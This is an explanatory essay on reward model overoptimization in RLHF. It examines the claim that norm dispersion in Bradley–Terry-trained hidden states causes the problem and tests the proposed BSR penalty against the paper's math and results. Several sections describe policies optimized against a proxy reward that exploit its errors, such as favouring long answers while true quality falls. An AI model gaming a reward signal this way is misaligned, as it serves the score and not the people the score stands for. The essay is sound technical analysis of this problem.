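# Hidden-state norm dispersion as a cause of reward model overoptimization

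## Reward models, the Bradley–Terry loss and two meanings of overoptimization

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how much people would like the response. AI developers use these scores to train chatbots, but training a chatbot too hard for a high score can make it worse while the score keeps rising. This is usually called overoptimization. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that training a reward model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss makes the internal vectors behind its scores vary too much in length from one input to the next, and that this spread is "the main source" of overoptimization. They propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), a penalty that pulls the average reward of each training batch towards zero.

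### What a reward model does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in two steps. Developers first collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people (or another AI model) which response is better, and train a reward model on these judgments. They then adjust the assistant, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher rewards. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. Both methods use the reward model in place of human judges, who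 could not rate every response generated.

Most reward models are converted language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the conversion: take off the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next token, and train the network to output a scalar instead. In the notation of Hong and colleagues, h(x, y) is the hidden state, the vector that the network computes at the last token of prompt x and response y. The reward head W_p is one more vector of the same size, and the reward is the dot product of the two:

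r(x, y) = W_p · h(x, y)

A dot product depends on the lengths of both vectors and the angle between them, so neither the length of a hidden state nor its reward determines the other. Norm dispersion is the spread of the length ||h(x, y)|| across inputs. It is distinct from the spread of the rewards, although the two can be correlated.

### The loss fixes margins and leaves levels free

The Bradley–Terry (BT) model dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Give the chosen response the reward r_w and the rejected response the reward r_l. The probability that people prefer the chosen one is then

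P = e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l). Only the margin, r_w − r_l, enters it, as a few small numbers show.

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 102 | 101 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
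| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged, but doubling them lowers it, because the pair was already in the right order and a wider margin means more confidence in that order. No finite margin brings the loss to zero, so training can keep lowering it by widening the margins of pairs the model already ranks correctly.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the free constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Practitioners therefore set the level of the rewards by other means. The InstructGPT team added a bias that gave human-written demonstrations an average reward of 0 before reinforcement learning began. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to compare scores across several reward models, which requires a common zero point, so they added a small penalty on (r_w + r_l)² to the training loss. The squared sum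 is 9 for rewards of 2 and 1, 41,209 for 102 and 101, and 0 for 0.5 and −0.5, though the margin is 1 in every case.

BSR is closely related to that penalty, but it applies to the mean of a whole batch. Hong and colleagues, who do not cite the earlier work, expect it to improve generalization, a more ambitious goal than the comparable scores Eisenstein and colleagues wanted.

### Two failures under one name

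Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the older meaning of the word its standard measurement. They picked a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, the "gold" reward. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and on these labels they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, best-of-n sampling followed the curve

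gold reward = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of gain and β governs how fast the gain erodes. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at d = α/β the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the same formula holds with log d in place of the d inside the bracket. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more preference data gave better gold scores. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a teaching text, describes a similar pattern in RLHF runs generally: the training reward keeps climbing while downstream evaluations peak and then decline.

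Overoptimization in this sense happens to a policy. The reward model stays fixed, while how strongly the policy is optimized against it varies.

Hong and colleagues say overoptimization occurs when a reward model's accuracy rises on the training set and similar data but stagnates or falls on unseen prompts or on responses from language models absent from the training data. This definition concerns excessive training of the reward model and does not involve a policy. A statistician would probably call it overfitting. Their summary of the earlier work blurs the difference between the two meanings. It presents overoptimization as a reward model's failure to generalize to the gold objective "due to excessive training", whereas Gao and colleagues trained their reward models first and then varied the optimization of the policy.

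The generalization failure can contribute to the policy failure. As a policy changes, its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. If the reward model scores unfamiliar responses inaccurately, it will overrate some of them, and optimization will push the policy towards those responses. Gao and colleagues expected these out-of-distribution failures to be the main reason the gold reward started to fall. They gave the example of a proxy that learns from its training data that longer answers are better, and keeps favouring length after it has stopped helping.

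Eisenstein and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models had similar accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But on summarization and helpful dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. On summarization, where the team also tracked agreement during reinforcement learning, agreement fell further as training changed the policy.

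Still, a policy can disappoint without any such failure. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, on familiar and unfamiliar text alike. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for lucky noise as much as for quality, and by a formula that Gao and colleagues derive for normally distributed scores, only half of the apparent gain is real. (Noise of this kind makes the gold reward lag behind the proxy but cannot make it fall, which is why they looked for a further cause.)

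Scarce data also limits how much optimization can raise the gold reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in gold reward cannot exceed a constant times √min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}. Here K is the divergence budget, M the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The bound holds for any method of fitting the proxy, so in that model changing the training loss cannot raise it. Their experimental results, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, closely matched the predicted shape (R² of 97% to 99%).

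A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists nine strong reward models whose scores on the benchmark range from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Evidence that BSR makes reward models more accurate on new data is therefore evidence about the newer meaning of overoptimization, and testing the older meaning requires an experiment that includes a policy.

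### What a gold model can measure

Human judgments are expensive, and people disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. A gold reward model can label any number of pairs and score a policy at every stage of its training, always by the same standard. According to Coste and colleagues, researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxies to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

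However, the method measures agreement with another model rather than directly measuring agreement with people. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation, because a mismatch between the labels and what humans actually want is a further source of overoptimization that their set-up cannot detect. They also warned that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a gold model may share the proxy's errors and therefore miss them.

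Both cautions apply to Hong and colleagues. Their gold model is ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). They chose it because it draws on a wide range of synthetic preference data and has a reputation for resisting common biases. On RewardBench, which tests reward models against known preferences, it scored 89.0 overall, close to the best at the time, but only 76.8 on the difficult chat comparisons. ArmoRM belongs to the same Llama 3 family as half of the proxies in the main comparison.

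ArmoRM's construction also complicates the argument. Wang and colleagues took the body of the network from an earlier BT reward model, froze it, and fitted new output layers on top. If BT training damages hidden states, ArmoRM's hidden states have the same damage. Comparisons between two proxies can still be valid because ArmoRM scores both, but a higher score only means closer agreement with ArmoRM.

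### Earlier remedies

Before BSR, ensembles were the best-known way to reduce overoptimization by changing the reward model. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with different random seeds and optimized against the lowest of the five scores, or against their mean minus a penalty for disagreement. This eliminated the fall in gold reward with best-of-n sampling, but PPO also needed a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it, because all the members sometimes make the same mistake, such as overrating a long answer that misses the question. A later paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), explains why adding members does not fix this. As an ensemble grows, its independent errors cancel and the policy converges to the one produced by optimizing the members' average reward, so any bias they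 share remains.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, come closest to the approach of Hong and colleagues because they also locate the problem in the hidden states. But they attribute it to the new reward head, which starts from random values, so training through it can distort the features that the language model learned in pretraining. They therefore kept the original text-generating layer alongside the reward head and trained both, using a text-generation loss to keep the hidden states useful for producing language.

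With 400,000 training examples and a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 73.2% on familiar data, but from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons from outside the training distribution. In best-of-n sampling with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the average gold score reached 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary reward model. Yang and colleagues therefore have evidence on both meanings of overoptimization, and their explanation does not involve norms. Freezing the hidden states gave the worst accuracy of any method they tried, so some change to them is necessary.

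### The claim in four links

Hong and colleagues state their own explanation at different strengths. The abstract says that they "show" norm dispersion to be the main source of overoptimization. The body of the paper introduces it as a hypothesis, inspired by work on overconfident image classifiers, that growing variance in ||h(x, y)|| is "a major cause". Someone who just wants a better reward model needs to know only whether BSR improves generalization. The explanation asks for more, because a penalty on average rewards might help for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. It requires four things to be true:

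1. BT training spreads the norms of the hidden states.
2. That spread harms generalization, rather than merely appearing alongside poor generalization.
3. BSR reduces the spread.
4. BSR improves generalization, and does so because it reduces the spread.

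## The mathematical argument and what the penalty does

Hong and colleagues start from the dot product that produces a reward. If ψ is the angle between the reward head and a hidden state, then

r(x, y) = ||W_p|| · ||h(x, y)|| · cos ψ

A positive reward can therefore rise if the head gets longer, the hidden state gets longer, or the angle between them shrinks. The BT loss keeps falling as margins widen, so training can drive all three. According to Hong and colleagues, the head's length hardly changes, so the margins widen through the hidden states, which spreads out the hidden-state norms.

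### The reward head barely moves

For a single pair, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds this vector to the reward head:

η · (1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) · (h_w − h_l)

The factor 1 − σ(r_w − r_l) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. It is 0.269 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs the model already ranks correctly and confidently have little effect. The step also grows with the representation distance, ||h_w − h_l||. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found this independently.

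For a correctly ranked pair, this step increases the head's norm, ||W_p||, because the dot product of W_p and h_w − h_l is the margin, which is positive. Nothing in the loss keeps the norm small. Yet it stayed near 1 throughout training for all four random seeds that Hong and colleagues plotted.

This follows from their settings. They draw the H entries of the head from a normal distribution with variance 1/(H + 1), so the head's expected squared length is H/(H + 1), just under 1. For models with 3 billion parameters, the peak learning rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶, and 51,200 training pairs in batches of 128 make 400 steps per pass through the data. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, which documents the software library they adapted, lists AdamW as the default optimizer. AdamW moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With their warm-up and decay, each weight can move by about 0.0006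 in one pass, which can change the length of a head with 3,072 weights by only about 3%.

The other weights each move just as little, but there are billions of them and their changes compound from layer to layer, so the hidden states can move much further. The head therefore stays constant because the learning rate is small and the run is short. With other settings, it could account for some of the growth.

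### Distance grows, though it does not have to

The margin is also a dot product. With φ as the angle between the head and the difference h_w − h_l,

r_w − r_l = ||W_p|| · ||h_w − h_l|| · cos φ

If ||W_p|| is about 1, the margin cannot exceed the representation distance. Training can then lower the loss only by moving the two hidden states apart or by turning their difference towards W_p.

A change in direction alone could lower the loss considerably. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between a random head and any given difference is typically about 0.018, so a distance of 50 gives a margin of about 0.9, positive or negative. Raising the cosine to 0.1 at the same distance would give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007. The mathematics therefore allows the distance to grow but doesn't require it. Hong and colleagues measured the distance, and their plots show it growing during training, on axes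 that run to 50 for Meta's Llama model and 40 for Alibaba's Qwen model.

### From distance to norm dispersion

The next step of the argument requires the growing distance to spread out the norms, but it doesn't have to. The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) are 8 apart, yet both have length 5, so a pair can have a large distance and no difference in norm. Conversely, if both hidden states in one pair have length 5 and both in another have length 50, the norms are widely dispersed even if the distance within each pair is tiny. The distance between two vectors is always at least the difference between their norms, but the argument requires a large distance to imply a large difference in norms.

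An exact identity separates the two contributions. If θ is the angle between the chosen and rejected hidden states, then

||h_w − h_l||² = (||h_w|| − ||h_l||)² + 2 · ||h_w|| · ||h_l|| · (1 − cos θ)

The squared gap in length comes from the norms alone. The rest is zero unless the vectors differ in direction, and for a given difference in direction it grows with their lengths.

Hong and colleagues plot both norms and distances, so their figures allow a rough calculation. The norm axes run only from about 90.75 to 92.75 for Llama-3.2 3B and from about 174 to 186 for Qwen2.5 3B. Suppose the two responses in a pair have norms at opposite ends of the norm axis, the most favourable case for norms, and a distance at the top of the distance axis.

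| | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest norm gap on the axis | 2 | 12 |
| Distance | 50 | 40 |
| Squared distance | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Part from norms | 4 (0.2%) | 144 (9%) |
| Part from direction | 2,496 (99.8%) | 1,456 (91%) |
| Angle between the hidden states | 32° | 12° |

At half these distances, norms could contribute at most 0.6% for Llama and 36% for Qwen. The Qwen figure is therefore less decisive, though it still assumes that every pair spans the whole axis.

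One weakness of this calculation is that Hong and colleagues discuss average norms in connection with the plot, and individual responses may vary more than averages do. But for norm differences to account for half of the squared distance at the top of the distance axis, the two norms in a pair would have to differ by about 35 for Llama and 28 for Qwen. That is almost 18 times the full range of the norm axis for Llama and more than twice the range for Qwen. On these numbers, representation distance mostly reflects differences in direction, so its growth is poor evidence that norms are spreading.

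The same figures suggest that norms have little influence on rewards. When Hong and colleagues later trained a policy against their BT reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B, average rewards were between about 1 and 3. A hidden state of length 180 with a reward of 3 is at 89° to the head. Changing its length across the full range of the norm axis changes the reward by about 0.2, while turning it by one degree changes the reward by about 3.

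### Why the norms lie so close together

Llama and Qwen models end with RMSNorm, which would explain the narrow range. RMSNorm rescales a vector so that the root mean square of its entries is 1, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Without those factors, every hidden state in a model would have the same length, the square root of its number of entries. That length is 55.4 for Llama-3.2 3B and 45.3 for Qwen2.5 3B. Average factors of about 1.7 for Llama and 4 for Qwen would give the lengths in the plots.

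Hong and colleagues do not say whether they take h before or after the final RMSNorm. It is probably after, because the trainer that Hugging Face documents is designed for the standard classification version of a model, in which the head takes the output of the final RMSNorm as its input. In that case, doubling the vector that enters RMSNorm would not change the length of h. The length could change only if the vector's direction shifted towards entries with larger or smaller learned factors, or if the factors themselves changed. Norm dispersion would then be a by-product of these changes and a poor candidate for an independent cause.

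Even so, the norms occupy a narrower range with BSR than with the plain BT loss, and their average shifts less on unseen data. A small change in norm could be a useful sign of a larger change in the hidden states without causing the errors.

### The analogy with overconfident classifiers

The hypothesis about norms came from image classification. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied the logits, the list of scores (one per class) that a classifier turns into probabilities. They treated this list as a vector and separated its norm, or length, from its direction. Multiplying all the scores by the same number above 1 doesn't change the top class and never lowers the classifier's confidence in it. So once the classifier gets a training image right, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the norm.

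Their measurements matched this account. As they trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, its average logit length grew, both on those photographs and on unfamiliar images of house numbers. They then trained a second network with the logit length fixed. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the ordinary network also accepted 50.3% of the house numbers, while the fixed-length network accepted 8.0%.

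The analogy explains why a reward model would keep widening margins that are already positive, but it fits the rest of the argument less well. Wei and colleagues measured logits, which correspond to the two rewards for a pair of responses, and not the hidden states from which a network computes them. They also got better at detecting unfamiliar images while classification accuracy stayed about the same. Hong and colleagues want to rank unfamiliar responses better, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

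A response whose cosine with the head is slightly smaller can still outrank another if its hidden state has a larger norm. The norms in the plots are so close that this can happen only when the two cosines are within about 2% of each other for Llama and 7% for Qwen, even if the norms lie at opposite ends of the axis.

### What BSR penalizes

For a batch of |B| prompts with two responses each, let m be the mean of all 2|B| rewards. BSR adds λm² to the BT loss, and Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.001 in their main comparison. Each reward contributes 1/(2|B|) of itself to m, so the derivative of m² with respect to any one reward is

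2m · 1/(2|B|) = m/|B|

BSR pushes every reward in the batch by the same amount. If the mean reward is positive, it pushes them all down, including those that are already negative.

The May 2025 preprint of their paper gives a different gradient, r(x_i, y_ij)/|B|, with each response's own reward in place of the mean. This is the gradient of a penalty on the mean of the squared rewards, which pulls each reward towards zero in proportion to its size. If the training code computes m² and differentiates it automatically, as is usual, the error doesn't affect the experiments, but it does affect the explanation. Hong and colleagues describe BSR as "penalizing abnormal reward outliers", and Xie and colleagues write that it suppresses extreme rewards. Both descriptions fit the printed gradient better than they fit m².

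Three small batches show the difference. The table also includes the penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues, (r_w + r_l)², averaged over the pairs.

| Batch of two pairs | BSR (m²) | Pair penalty | Mean of squared rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −10) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 50.5 |
| (6, 4) and (5, 3) | 20.25 | 82 | 21.5 |
| (5, 3) and (−3, −5) | 0 | 64 | 17 |

The batch with the most extreme rewards, 10 and −10, incurs no BSR penalty because its rewards sum to zero. The moderate rewards of 6, 4, 5 and 3 incur a large penalty because they are all positive. In the last row, the two prompts have opposite reward levels, which incurs the pair penalty but not the BSR penalty.

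A short formula accounts for all nine numbers. Write p for the average reward of a pair, so that the chosen response has p plus half the margin and the rejected response has p minus half the margin. Then

mean of squared rewards = m² + Var(p) + (mean squared margin)/4

where Var(p) is the variance of the pair averages within the batch. BSR penalizes only m². The pair penalty, divided by four, covers m² + Var(p). Only the penalty on squared rewards also includes the margins, and wide margins are what the explanation blames for stretching the hidden states.

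Hugging Face offers the pair penalty as an optional setting, switched off by default, with a recommended weight of 0.01. It would have made a natural comparison for BSR, but Hong and colleagues do not include it among their baselines. (The original formula of Eisenstein and colleagues has a plus sign in an objective they maximize, which would reward large sums. The sign should be negative.)

At λ = 0.001, BSR can shift the average reward even though its push is small. When m is 1, that push is about 270 times weaker than the push of the BT loss on either reward in a pair with a margin of 1. But the BT loss pushes the two rewards equally hard in opposite directions, so it doesn't push their average either way, and nothing in the loss opposes BSR there. The policy training logs support this. For the reward models based on Qwen2.5 3B, the plotted rewards run from 1 to 3 with the BT loss and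 from −0.75 to 1 with BSR, so the level drops by about two points while the range barely narrows.

### How BSR could still improve generalization

A single batch understates what BSR does over a whole run. Training draws batches at random, and pairs that cancel in one batch may not cancel in the next. Suppose half of all pairs have an average reward of 4 and the other half −4, as in the last row of the table. Among random batches of two pairs, half cancel and have an m² of 0, while the other half have an m² of 16, so the average penalty is 8. In general, if μ is the mean of p over the whole data set and the batch contains |B| independent pairs,

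E[m²] = μ² + Var(p)/|B|

where the variance is now taken over the whole data set. BSR therefore restrains differences in level between prompts, but only weakly. In batches of 128 the penalty in this example is 0.125, compared with 16 for a quarter of the pair penalty. Margins do not appear in the formula for any batch size.

The strength of this effect also depends on whether each processor computes its own mean, which Hong and colleagues do not specify. They train on several processors with a global batch size of 128. If each processor computes its own mean over eight pairs, the library's default, the weight on Var(p) would be 16 times greater than with a global mean. If each processor had only one pair, BSR would become a quarter of the pair penalty.

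Shifting both rewards in a pair equally cannot reorder them, but BSR could improve accuracy indirectly, because all the rewards come from shared parameters. The paper's reward head has no separate constant term to absorb a shift, so BSR has to shift the rewards by changing W_p or the hidden states. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the training of reward models with a linear head depends on the responses mainly through their hidden representations. An update for one set of responses can therefore change the scores of others with related representations.

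The effect on the head is easy to calculate. Let h̄ be the average hidden state in the batch. A gradient step on λm² subtracts 2ηλm · h̄ from W_p, and the margin of a new pair with hidden states h′_w and h′_l changes by

−2ηλm · h̄ · (h′_w − h′_l)

This can reorder two unseen responses if they differ along the direction of h̄.

That suggests BSR could help in a way that doesn't involve norms. The head starts with random values, so it gives some arbitrary weight to whatever the hidden states have in common. In familiar pairs this adds nearly the same amount to both rewards, so the BT loss does little to remove it. In unfamiliar pairs the amounts may differ enough to put the responses in the wrong order. BSR would reduce the arbitrary weight because that weight shifts the average reward away from zero, which BSR penalizes. This is a conjecture, but it follows more directly from the formula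 for BSR than the norm-based explanation does.

By comparison, BSR's direct effect on norms is very small. For the Qwen hidden state of length 180 with a reward of 3, removing the whole component that produces the reward reduces the length by only 0.025. If BSR noticeably narrows the spread of norms, it must do so through wider changes in the network.

### What the mathematics establishes

The mathematics does not fully establish any of the four links in the explanation. It shows that widening the margins always lowers the BT loss and that, with a head of fixed length, the hidden states must move apart or turn to widen them. Links 1 and 3, that training spreads the norms of the hidden states and that BSR narrows that spread, are measured results that don't follow from the loss functions. Link 2, that the spread harms generalization, rests on an analogy with classifiers and on any correlation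 found in the experiments. Link 4 is the claim that BSR improves generalization and does so by reducing the spread. The first half also needs an experiment, and the second half needs one that changes the norms while holding the direction of the hidden states and the level of the rewards fixed.

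## Experiments against a gold reward model

Hong and colleagues tested BSR by training reward models to imitate ArmoRM, their gold model, and then checking how often these models agreed with it on other data. They compared five training losses this way. They then trained one policy against a BT reward model and another against a BSR reward model, which makes this the part of their work that addresses both meanings of overoptimization.

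### Training data and test sets

The prompts come from UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a public collection of 63,967 chatbot instructions, each with responses from four language models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranges from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. GPT-4 was used for the original ratings, but Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM to determine which response in each pair was better.

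For training they took 51,200 prompts and two of the four responses to each. Their reward models started from Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion), after a round of ordinary chat training. They trained each one with four random seeds. Four test sets vary what the reward model has already met:

| Test set | Prompts | Responses | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Training prompts | The two responses left over from training | Accuracy |
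| New prompts | 12,800 other prompts | Four from the original 17 models | Kendall's τ |
| New responses | Training prompts | Four from new models | Kendall's τ |
| Both new | 12,800 other prompts | Four from new models | Kendall's τ |

The new models are Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Mistral-7B. (The prompt counts don't quite add up. After removing duplicates, Hong and colleagues had 62,282 prompts, which leaves 11,082 for testing and not 12,800.)

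Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. Four responses form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. If there are no ties and the models agree on a share a of the pairs, then

τ = 2a − 1

A τ of 0.6 therefore means agreement on 80% of pairs, and random guessing gives 0 on average. This conversion makes the in-domain accuracies comparable with the other scores. The four BT models agreed with ArmoRM on 81% to 85% of pairs in-domain. Agreement was nearly unchanged with new prompts, again 81% to 85%, but fell to between 76% and 81% with responses from new models.

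Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar response styles. The new pairs may also be harder to judge, because all four new models are fairly small and their responses may be closer in quality than those of GPT-4 and Pythia-12B. ArmoRM's scores may also contribute to the drop. Wang and colleagues corrected them for a bias towards long answers and chose the size of the correction so that the bias vanished on UltraFeedback, but it may remain on responses from other models. Both possibilities make it harder to tell how much of the drop is a failure to generalize.

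### BSR against the plain loss

The scores below are for the BT loss first and BSR second.

| Reward model | In-domain accuracy | New prompts (τ) | New responses (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.8132 → 0.8130 | 0.6157 → 0.6198 | 0.5115 → 0.5246 | 0.5065 → 0.5206 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.8415 → 0.8423 | 0.6835 → 0.6849 | 0.5601 → 0.5618 | 0.5566 → 0.5573 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.8478 → 0.8491 | 0.6790 → 0.7020 | 0.6195 → 0.6402 | 0.6090 → 0.6306 |
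| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.8496 → 0.8541 | 0.7050 → 0.7202 | 0.5917 → 0.5991 | 0.5870 → 0.6106 |

BSR scores higher in all twelve comparisons on unseen data, while in-domain accuracy changes by less than half a point, as should happen if BSR improves generalization. But the gains are small. When both prompts and responses are new, agreement rises by 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points for the two Llama models, 1.2 points for the larger Qwen model and 0.04 points for the smaller one. For the three models that clearly improve, BSR closes 12% to 22% of the gap between in-domain agreement and agreement on the hardest test set.

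The table of results doesn't show how much the scores vary between seeds, so it is unclear whether gains of this size are reliable. There are enough test prompts that sampling them adds a standard error of at most about 0.008 to each τ. Seeds could matter more, because Eisenstein and colleagues measured variation between seeds as large as most of the gains here. But their seeds included different pretraining runs, so the variation in this experiment is probably smaller. The twelve wins are also weaker evidence than twelve independent wins would be, because the same few models produced all of them.

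For Qwen2.5 3B with BSR, the score with both new looks odd because it is 0.0115 higher than the score with new responses, although the test is supposed to be harder. For every other combination of model and loss, it is either lower or at most 0.0014 higher. If the true value for Qwen2.5 3B were no higher than its new-responses score of 0.5991, the gain for this model would be about half as large.

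Hong and colleagues observe that BSR's advantage grows with model size, and this holds within each family on all four test sets. But each family has only two sizes, and the larger models were also trained at a lower learning rate.

The scores are single values for finished reward models, but Hong and colleagues define overoptimization as a pattern that develops during training. A model can score worse on unseen data throughout training without showing that pattern. Accuracy curves for all four test sets over the course of training would show whether BT models pass a turning point and whether BSR delays it.

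### Three rival losses as tests of the explanation

The other three losses are mainly useful for testing whether norm dispersion harms generalization. If it does, a loss that increases dispersion should do worse than the BT loss, and a loss that restrains it should do better.

| Loss | In-domain accuracy (average) | Llama 1B, both new (τ) | Qwen 1.5B, both new (τ) | Llama 3B, both new (τ) | Qwen 3B, both new (τ) |
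|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 0.838 | 0.5065 | 0.5566 | 0.6090 | 0.5870 |
| BSR | 0.840 | 0.5206 | 0.5573 | 0.6306 | 0.6106 |
| BT-Hinge | 0.836 | 0.5131 | 0.5561 | 0.6100 | 0.5685 |
| BT-DR | 0.829 | 0.4937 | 0.5201 | 0.5849 | 0.5564 |
| BT-Norm | 0.810 | 0.4488 | 0.4507 | 0.5509 | 0.5282 |

**BT-DR** adds two terms to the BT loss:

−log σ(r_w − r_l) − log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

The terms that BT-DR adds to the BT loss push the chosen reward up and the rejected reward down without limit. For rewards of 2.5 and −2.5, they push each reward about 11 times as hard as the BT term does, so Hong and colleagues expected BT-DR to disperse the norms even more than the BT loss does. BT-DR did worse than the BT loss on every test set, and they count this as support for their hypothesis.

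However, BT-DR also changes what a reward means. It trains the reward model to score every chosen response above zero and every rejected response below zero, however good the rejected one is. Suppose two responses are both good, and the chosen one has a reward of 3 and the rejected one a reward of 2. The BT term pushes the rejected response's reward down with a strength of 0.27, and the added terms push it down with a further 0.88. If the same response were the chosen one in another pair, the loss would push its reward up.

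Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced the BT-DR loss in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* for reasoning problems, where the rejected answer is wrong. They used the plain BT loss for their UltraFeedback pairs and called the absolute level of rewards a "non-issue" where preferences are relative. Hong and colleagues, however, applied BT-DR to UltraFeedback. On the data mixture Yuan and colleagues designed the loss for, removing the added terms lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 82.4% to 78.3%. A loss that should widen the spread of norms can therefore improve accuracy on an outside benchmark, although Yuan and colleagues did not measure norms either.

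**BT-Hinge** borrows the hinge loss from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. In its usual form it is

max(0, c − (r_w − r_l))

where c is a target margin. Once a pair reaches the target, the loss is zero and training has no reason to widen the margin further. This is the most direct test of the idea that endless widening does the damage, and the results are mixed. With both prompts and responses new, BT-Hinge beats the BT loss by 0.0066 and 0.0010 on the Llama models and loses by 0.0005 and 0.0185 on the Qwen models. Hong and colleagues cite the occasional wins as support, but the largest difference goes the other way. They also give no value for c, and a target that few pairs ever reached would restrain very little.

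**BT-Norm** adapts the method of Wei and colleagues for overconfident image classifiers. It treats the two rewards as a vector and divides the margin by that vector's length:

u = (r_w − r_l) / √(r_w² + r_l²)

The loss is then −log σ(u), which removes any incentive to enlarge the rewards, since doubling both leaves u unchanged. BT-Norm came last on every test set for every model, although it should have done well if norm growth were the main problem. Hong and colleagues conclude that the reward needs the information in the norm and that a gentler restraint is better.

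The formula suggests another reason. Write d for the margin and p for the average of the two rewards. Then r_w² + r_l² = 2p² + d²/2, so

u = d / √(2p² + d²/2) ≤ √2

During training, the model's preference probability cannot exceed σ(√2), or about 0.80, so the loss cannot fall below 0.218. A pair with rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 reaches this limit, as does a pair with rewards of 10 and −10. Training therefore cannot teach the model that GPT-4 beats Pythia-12B by a wider margin than it beats a close rival. A reward model probably needs to learn such differences to rank four responses on one scale.

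Wei and colleagues avoided such a low limit on u by also dividing by a temperature, which they set to 0.04 for CIFAR-10. For two rewards, that would raise the limit from 1.4 to about 35. Hong and colleagues left the temperature out, which is the same as setting it to 1, a value that Wei and colleagues warned makes the loss hard to optimize.

Wei and colleagues, whose work inspired the hypothesis, found that shrinking the logit norms was not enough to stop a network from mistaking unfamiliar images for familiar ones. They tried a penalty on the norms, a gentler constraint than normalization, and the average norm on familiar images fell from 12.8 to 1.9. But the network mistook 57.6% of unfamiliar images for familiar ones, compared with 49.5% without the penalty and 15.7% with normalization.

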